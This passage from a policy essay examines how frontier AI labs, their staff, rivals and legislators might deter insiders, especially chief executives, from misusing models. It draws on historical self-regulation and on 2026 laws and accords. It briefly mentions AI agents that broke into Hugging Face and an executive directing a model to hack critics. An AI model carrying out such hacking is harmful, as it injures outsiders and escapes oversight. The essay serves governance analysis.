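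On the other reading, the staff punished a board that had abused its power. The directors gave no examples of what Altman had done. According to the employees' letter, the directors told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. An employee who cared deeply about outsiders could reasonably have thought that the directors were about to wreck a safety-minded institution for reasons they would not explain. The law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or security.

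Later disclosures suggest that staff had very little information to act on. Court filings in 2025 showed that Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Hardly any of the letter's signers can have seen the memo. Sutskever himself signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

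The episode is evidence of what staff do when the facts are unclear. They backed Altman, whom they knew, against directors whom most of them had never worked with. It doesn't show that they would defend a leader whom they knew to have misused a model, because nobody had accused Altman of that. But an accusation that an executive had misused a model would probably also begin with unclear facts, and the executive would be there to give his side. The board would need to show its evidence to the staff quickly, or have an evaluator whom the staff trusted do so.

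### Staff who resigned or spoke out

Other staff have acted against their employers for the sake of people outside. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, until OpenAI abandoned the policy. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked the labs to let employees warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation.

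More such cases followed in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. In the New York Times, she objected to its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, where users had confided medical fears and private troubles. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over its contract with the US Department of Defense. She said the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and about weapons that kill without human authorisation.

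The dispute behind that contract also produced the best evidence that lab staff share a norm about harm to outsiders. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the same limits, although their employers stood to gain the business Anthropic was losing. OpenAI took a contract anyway, but after criticism it added more explicit language against domestic surveillance.

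McAdams and Rasmusen ask why people who have not been hurt ever go to the trouble of punishing a wrongdoer. Sometimes they profit from it, as a Maghribi merchant did by avoiding a known cheat. When they don't, they must care about something other than money, such as their own conscience or the esteem of people who share their beliefs. Kokotajlo's choice is hard to explain without a motive of this kind.

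Resignations are mild sanctions, though. A lab with thousands of employees can replace one, and the person who leaves can no longer refuse an order or notice problems inside the lab. Sharma's letter gave few details of anything Anthropic had done wrong, perhaps because he could not share them, and outsiders can't do much with a general warning. The people who resign also tend to be those most worried about misuse, so each departure leaves a workforce slightly more willing to go along with it.

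Staff are much more powerful when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, saying that democracies should lead in AI. The employees had changed Google's policy, but no continuing sanction kept the change in place.

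Staff could organise against Maven because they could read about it. When they signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, the danger it addressed was already widely discussed in the industry. If an executive privately misused a model, staff would have no shared concern to organise around until somebody disclosed it.

### When members gain by punishing harm to others

Outsiders would be safer if rival labs had a selfish reason to punish misuse. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry. If one lab's leader used a model to attack people, legislators might restrict all the labs. This gives each lab a reason to care about the others' insider controls, but also a reason to help hide a failure.

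Suppose that a lab learns that a rival's chief executive has misused a model, and that it would lose 50 if the public found out, through new regulation and lost trust. It can denounce him, which makes the offence public for certain, or keep quiet. Write r for the chance that the public would find out anyway, and suppose that denouncing him lowers the chance of another such offence by d. Speaking out then costs the lab (1 − r) × 50 in extra exposure now, and saves it d × r × 50 later. It is worthwhile only when

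r > 1/(1 + d).

If d is 0.2, the lab gains from speaking out only if r, the chance that the public finds out anyway, is at least 83 per cent. If r is only 0.4, the lab loses 30 by speaking out and saves 4. Even if speaking out prevented a repeat that was otherwise certain, r would have to be above a half. The 50 cancels out, so a worse scandal does not make the lab any more willing to speak.

The calculation leaves out quiet punishment, which INPO mostly used. A few labs could do the same, for example by privately refusing to share security findings until the rival's board had removed the executive. But outsiders can't tell quiet punishment from no punishment. The calculation also assumes that the public blames all labs alike, as it did chemical companies. If customers left the offender for its rivals, a rival would gain by exposing the executive. California's suit in November 2026 named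 only OpenAI, which suggests that people can tell the labs apart, although a new statute would bind them all.

Anything that raises r, the chance that the public will find out anyway, improves the labs' incentives toward one another. Embedded evaluators who can publish, journalists with sources inside the labs, and staff who can report misuse without losing their careers all raise it. Rivals then have less to gain from silence and more to gain from good controls at every lab.

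Groups also punish harm to outsiders whom they regard as their own people. After the Second World War the Diamond Dealers Club refused to deal with Germans, though its members must have lost some business. The club was punishing the harm done to Jews across Europe, most of whom had nothing to do with diamonds. The boycott led to an antitrust suit in 1951, and the club then added an article to its bylaws warning members against restraining trade. Labs that jointly boycotted an offender could also face antitrust suits, even if their motives were good.

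Lab staff may sometimes be among the people their work puts at risk. New England whalers could ruin a fishery and retire before the damage reached them, but an engineer who helps someone seize control of his country has to live there afterwards, as do his family and friends. He has much less at stake when the target is a foreign ministry or a company he has never heard of. An executive planning an operation at home would therefore have reason to present it as aimed at foreigners, or to divide the work so that nobody who helped could see whom it was for.

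## The law behind private enforcement

People whom a group's norms don't protect mostly have to rely on the state. The groups also relied on it, more than the phrase "order without law" suggests, and even the diamond dealers could rely on the New York courts.

### What the courts did for diamond dealers

New York courts hold members of the Diamond Dealers Club to their promise to arbitrate. If one member sues another over a parcel of stones, the other can ask the judge to stop the case and send it to the club. The judge is not allowed to consider who is likely to be right. The winner of an arbitration has a year to ask a court to confirm the award. If the court confirms it, the award becomes a court judgment, and a sheriff can take the money from the loser's bank account.

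The loser can challenge an award on little except procedure. A judge will set it aside if, for example, an arbitrator took a bribe or decided something the parties had never put to him. A judge will almost never set it aside for a mistake about the facts or the law, and such mistakes are hard to find because the club's arbitrators give no reasons. An expelled member, such as the price-list publisher Martin Rapaport, has more grounds for a challenge because he is contesting how the club treated him.

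Scholars disagree about how much the courts mattered. Bernstein thought that winners in arbitration could have courts confirm their awards but rarely needed to. Richman thinks that asking a court would be futile, because the club has its own punishments precisely where courts fail. He argues in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* that even a lien on the diamonds will not reliably stop a dealer who intends to flee with them.

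Both are probably right, but about different dealers. A court order is very useful against a man who has a house in Brooklyn and won't pay the $80,000 he owes, but useless against one who has already fled the country. The courts may have helped most by refusing to rehear disputes that the club's arbitrators had decided, which made the club's rulings final.

Rival labs could get the same backing by signing a contract. If five labs agreed to arbitrate accusations about insider controls, federal law would require American courts to enforce the agreement and, with similar narrow exceptions, the arbitrator's award. The labs would first have to agree on what counts as a breach and what the penalty is, and they have not promised one another anything that specific.

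### When a trade needs its own punishments

Courts will collect an arbitrator's award, so trades have little obvious reason to organise boycotts as well, and most don't. Richman takes this as support for his view that private legal systems exist to enforce promises, not to provide cheaper hearings. He also points to Mumbai, where diamond merchants had no arbitrators or binding arbitration when he interviewed them in 2008. Merchants who couldn't settle a quarrel took it to a senior, respected person in the trade. They punished cheats without a tribunal, so providing one can't have been the purpose of their system.

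Private punishment works only on people who value their good name, so merchants are reluctant to deal with a newcomer who hasn't earned one, however honest he is. Established firms then face less competition and find it easier to fix prices. Richman concludes that trades punish privately only when the extra security is worth shutting people out, and that this is why most such systems faded once governments provided reliable courts.

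Richman's argument fits diamonds better than cotton. Cotton merchants had offices, warehouses and bank loans, so a court could have found them easily. But courts would have struggled to judge the grade of a bale quickly and keep a firm's finances private, which seems more a problem with hearings than with enforcement. Richman could answer that merchants' concern for their reputations also made them keep promises that no tribunal could have judged, and Bernstein's interviews give this some support.

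His reasoning applies differently to a lab's engineers and its chief executive. An engineer who sells model weights resembles the diamond thief. A court can jail him if he stays, but it can't get the copies back, and it can do very little once he has left for a country that wanted them. The chief executive won't flee, and a court could reach his house, fortune and reputation if he had broken a law and it had evidence against him. In his case, private enforcement can mainly add information, since his staff may know things that prosecutors don't.

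The harm of excluding outsiders is also relevant to the labs. If the leading companies shared warnings about dishonest staff only among themselves, an offender would find his next job most easily at a start-up.

### No law, courts in reserve and supervised rules

We can distinguish three relations between private rules and the state. With *no law*, people enforce their rules themselves, without help from the state. With *courts in reserve*, a private body writes the rules, and a court will enforce the underlying contract if asked. With *supervised rules*, a regulator must approve the private body's rules and can step in when that body fails to act.

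| Arrangement | Historical cases | The state's part |
|---|---|---|
| No law | Shasta County ranchers, over strays; whalers, at sea; chemical companies, under Responsible Care | General law of property and crime, and pollution law for the chemical plants |
| Courts in reserve | Diamond dealers in New York; cotton merchants; FIFA; the Maghribi traders, though scholars dispute how far | Holds members to arbitration and enforces awards |
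| Between the two kinds of backing | Nuclear operators, through their institute | Doesn't approve the institute's grades, but can close a plant |
| Supervised rules | American stockbrokers | Approves rules, hears appeals, can punish brokers itself |

The cases in the top row still operated within a good deal of law, such as the property law that settled who owned which field. Smugglers and the mafia, whom Richman also discusses, come closest to operating without law, because they can't ask a court to enforce an illegal bargain.

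The best-known supervised rules are those for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, but every American brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong to it. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how it works. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, sets the terms for its board, and a majority of the directors must come from outside the industry. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect at once, and the SEC then has sixty days to reverse it. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first. FINRA can fine a broker, suspend him or bar him for life, and he can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

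Competition law limits joint sanctions, because American courts have traditionally treated an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone as illegal in itself. A statute can, however, permit joint sanctions by a supervised body such as FINRA.

Labs can turn to the courts if private enforcement of their staff rules fails, because employment contracts are legally binding, but almost no law backs the promises labs make to one another.

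### What stands behind the labs' rules now

An American lab can dismiss most employees on the spot and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Stealing trade secrets has been a federal crime since 1996, and since 2016 companies have been able to sue over it in federal court too. Engineers can be convicted under these laws, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding was, but the process is slow.

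They do much less about his superiors. Trade secrets belong to the company, and the chief executive largely decides who may use them. The federal computer-crime statute has a similar gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the statute, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An executive with an account on an internal model could make the same argument. He would still commit a crime if he used the model to break into someone else's computers, but prosecutors would need to trace the attack to him.

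Under Delaware company law, shareholders can sue directors who ignored clear warnings or had no system for receiving them. These suits seldom succeed, and they protect outsiders only to the extent that harming outsiders also hurts the company.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that the signatories did not choose a single testing method. They agreed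 only to meet regularly and work on standards.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It may still gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A judge deciding whether a lab had been careless could ask why it lacked an audit that all its rivals had promised. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several labs, could also treat a broken public promise as deception.

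None of this is aimed at people. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, under which companies must make sure that their technology "behaves as intended" and that models don't hack other systems "in unintended ways". If a chief executive tells a model to hack a newspaper and it does, it is behaving as he intended. The board committee is the most useful part, since its members could also ask for reports on staff and leaders. But they can choose not to, and at Meta the chief executive controls most of the votes that elect them.

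California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Act protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, and developers must give them an anonymous way to do so.

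The definition of catastrophic risk has a gap, however. It covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of damage, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that an executive planned and supervised would therefore not qualify under that part. Another part of the definition might still cover him, for instance if he had the model help make a biological weapon.

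The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state's newer law, SB 813, was enacted as Chapter 179 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announces the governor's signature and gives 1 January as the law's effective date. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, however, reports that the bill failed.

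LawAI's description fits an earlier version of SB 813. The first AI version of the bill let a developer defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the legislature then dropped the protection altogether. On 24 August it also removed a proposed state commission and the state's power to set minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed both of these changes in a letter.

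The remaining provisions are modest. By January 2028 a state agency must work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and is later sued, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. A companion measure, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 defines an audit as a check on the internal controls that state law requires, so an auditor could test whether a lab protects its weights from its own staff.

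**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's transparency act but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News (*NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026). Illinois's law also requires developers to publish a framework, and it adds an outside audit.

An audit of this kind suits insider controls better than a test of the model does. A member of Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that independent verification should be a "crash test" of AI products, not a check on whether a lab keeps its word. He may well be right about biological weapons. But testing a model can't show who is able to switch off its logs, and the only way to find out is to check whether the lab does what it said.

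**The European Union.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed commits them to guard against insider threats, including by vetting people who have access to unreleased weights. These duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The AI Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes and doesn't affect anybody's rights. An executive who used an unreleased model against his European critics would surely affect their rights, so the exemption wouldn't apply, but the Commission could act only if it found out.

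| Law or promise | Position in November 2026 | Engineer who takes the weights | Chief executive who misuses a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret and employment law | In force | Yes | Barely, unless he commits another crime |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Not mentioned | Only if the board committee asks |
| California transparency act | In force | Yes, through the security rules | Partly, through reports on internal use |
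| California SB 813 | Signed; agency has until January 2028 | If the lab hires an auditor | If the lab hires an auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois audit law | Enacted | If the lab's framework covers it | If the lab's framework covers it |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Commission can fine | Yes, through the security duties | Doubtful if the model stays internal |

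The right-hand column is weak throughout, because legislators have mostly been thinking about what models do by themselves or in the hands of customers.

### Who should write and check the rules

Several people have proposed ways to fill the gaps without having a government agency write technical rules, because agencies know less about the systems than the labs do and move more slowly.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a very low risk of a particular kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these competing regulators. In Dean Ball's version, *private governance*, developers can choose to join a certified private body in return for protection from some lawsuits. The legal scholar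 Kevin Frazier has also argued for private governance. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar scheme, in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity.

Under Ball's scheme, if one member's failure leads the government to decertify the whole body, all the members lose their protection. They therefore have a reason to watch one another, much as the nuclear utilities did. Thomas replies that this works only if a body has enough members to exert pressure. With about five leading American labs divided among several bodies, a lab might be the only large member of its body.

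A certificate might reasonably give a lab legal protection when a customer has tricked it. But it would be perverse for the certificate to protect the lab from claims by people whom an insider, such as its chief executive, had deliberately harmed.

Regulating by outcomes is harder still. The goal is that nobody inside a lab misuses a model, but outsiders can't distinguish a lab without misuse from one where misuse went undetected. Thomas notes that a government checking outcomes would have to repeat the private regulators' tests. He prefers rules about process, which are easier to verify. With insider controls, for example, an inspector can see whether two people approved each copy of the weights.

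His own proposal is a FINRA for frontier AI. Congress would create a supervising agency, recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the organisation that writes the rules, and make every large developer join it. Because every lab would be under the same rules, none would lose customers by being careful. He wants the new body to deal with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, but doesn't mention misuse by insiders.

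Labs could learn from the brokerage industry, which has dealt with dishonest insiders for decades. Brokers have to store their records in a form that nobody can alter, or that shows every alteration, and a lab's access logs would need roughly the same protection. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has thirty days to tell FINRA why, and investors can look up much of the broker's record online. Under a similar rule for labs, an engineer who broke insider controls couldn't resign quietly and start afresh at a rival.

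Even this doesn't keep offenders out. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but many soon found work at other firms, which tended to employ more offenders already. Employers can check the register for past misconduct, but some hire offenders anyway. FINRA can also bar the worst offenders from the industry, which no AI lab can do to another lab's employee.

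Supervised bodies have sometimes failed badly. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many of the most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers, under SEC supervision, but had not stopped the practice. The dealers largely gave it up in several leading stocks as soon as newspapers reported the finding. An AI body with a dozen rich and politically powerful members would be at least as easy for them to influence. Thomas accepts this and wants strong independent directors and whistleblower protections, but argues that a dozen firms are much easier to watch than FINRA's three thousand.

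### Auditors whom the labs choose

LawAI, a research group that studies law and AI, objects that under most of these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Good evidence for this comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran between 2009 and 2011 with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

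SB 813 bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but it lets labs pay their auditors and doesn't stop them from dropping an auditor whose report they disliked. But an auditor has a reputation to protect. Suppose he has five equally valuable clients, a harsh report has a 50 per cent chance of losing him the client it concerns, and he loses all five if somebody exposes a lenient report. He is better off being honest if the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. With one client, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

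So it would help if the same few auditors worked for all the labs, but the case of Arthur Andersen suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000. The Enron scandal destroyed the firm in 2002. The partners who handled Enron presumably worried more about keeping Enron than about the rest of the firm's clients.

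LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. This is a sensible way to handle accidents, but it works poorly for a chief executive's deliberate misuse, because insurers generally refuse to cover harm that the insured causes on purpose. Thomas adds that private insurers have never been willing to cover much of the loss from a true catastrophe. American nuclear plants, for example, can each buy only $500 million of private cover, less than the cover for a single airliner.

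The Gujarat reforms would transfer more easily. A public body could collect a fee from each lab, assign its auditors, and occasionally send a second team to repeat their work. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compared this to the outside checks on aircraft, medicines and company accounts. The bill would be a big improvement on the accord, but LawAI classes it as a scheme in which developers pick their own verifiers.

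### Private rules first and law later

Supporters of the accord can say that private rules are only the labs' starting point. The accord's text says that turning the commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops. This position is reasonable, because nobody yet knows exactly what an outside audit of a frontier lab should contain, and legislators who guessed now might lock a bad test into law for years.

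Law has often grown out of private rules. American stock exchanges had governed themselves for well over a century before Congress placed them under the SEC in 1934, and the new law built on the exchanges' own rules. California's transparency act required the kind of safety framework that several labs had already begun to publish. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's task force on AI, seems to be thinking along these lines. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that his group was considering mandatory incident reports that would build on the accord. The group's recommendations are due about the beginning of February 2027.

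The opposing claim is that private schemes take away the demand for law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) by telling voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes to cut pollution. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and all the leading American labs signed the accord.

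The American video game industry did this in 1994. After Senate hearings on violent games, it created its own age ratings, and Congress dropped a bill that would have imposed ratings. Parents arguably got what they needed, so preventing a law isn't always a loss. But age ratings are printed on the box, so anyone can see whether the industry is keeping its promise.

It is too early to tell which way the accord will go. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". But the president had rejected new rules before anybody signed, so the accord may have given him a reason for a decision he had already made. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with his June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier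 models before release.

Legislatures tend to regulate self-governing industries after a disaster. Congress created the SEC after the crash of 1929, and it ended the accounting profession's self-regulation after Enron. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face gave legislators a reason to think about agents, and Clayton's remarks on reporting are about products that hack websites. Human insiders have caused no comparable scandal at an AI lab, so rules prompted by this year's incidents may well not cover them. Waiting for a scandal is also riskier with AI labs than it was with stockbrokers, because the first serious misuse might go undiscovered or leave the offender too powerful to punish.

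A legislature could avoid some of this by fixing a date in advance. It could let the labs write their own insider controls, but provide that from, say, 2028 an outside body must hold a copy of the access logs and may test the controls. From then on, any employee could also talk to that body. The labs would have time to find out what works, knowing that the outside body would eventually check.

The choice of regulator would matter a great deal, because a government can misuse a model too. The first route to a coup in the Forethought paper involves a head of state, and the Trump administration has already retaliated against Anthropic over its limits on military use. An agency that answered to the president and could read every lab's logs would make it harder for a lab's chief executive to abuse a model secretly, but it might also show the president which engineers were getting in his way. Having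 a private body hold the logs and a court decide when an official may read them would reduce that risk, but it would be somewhat slower.
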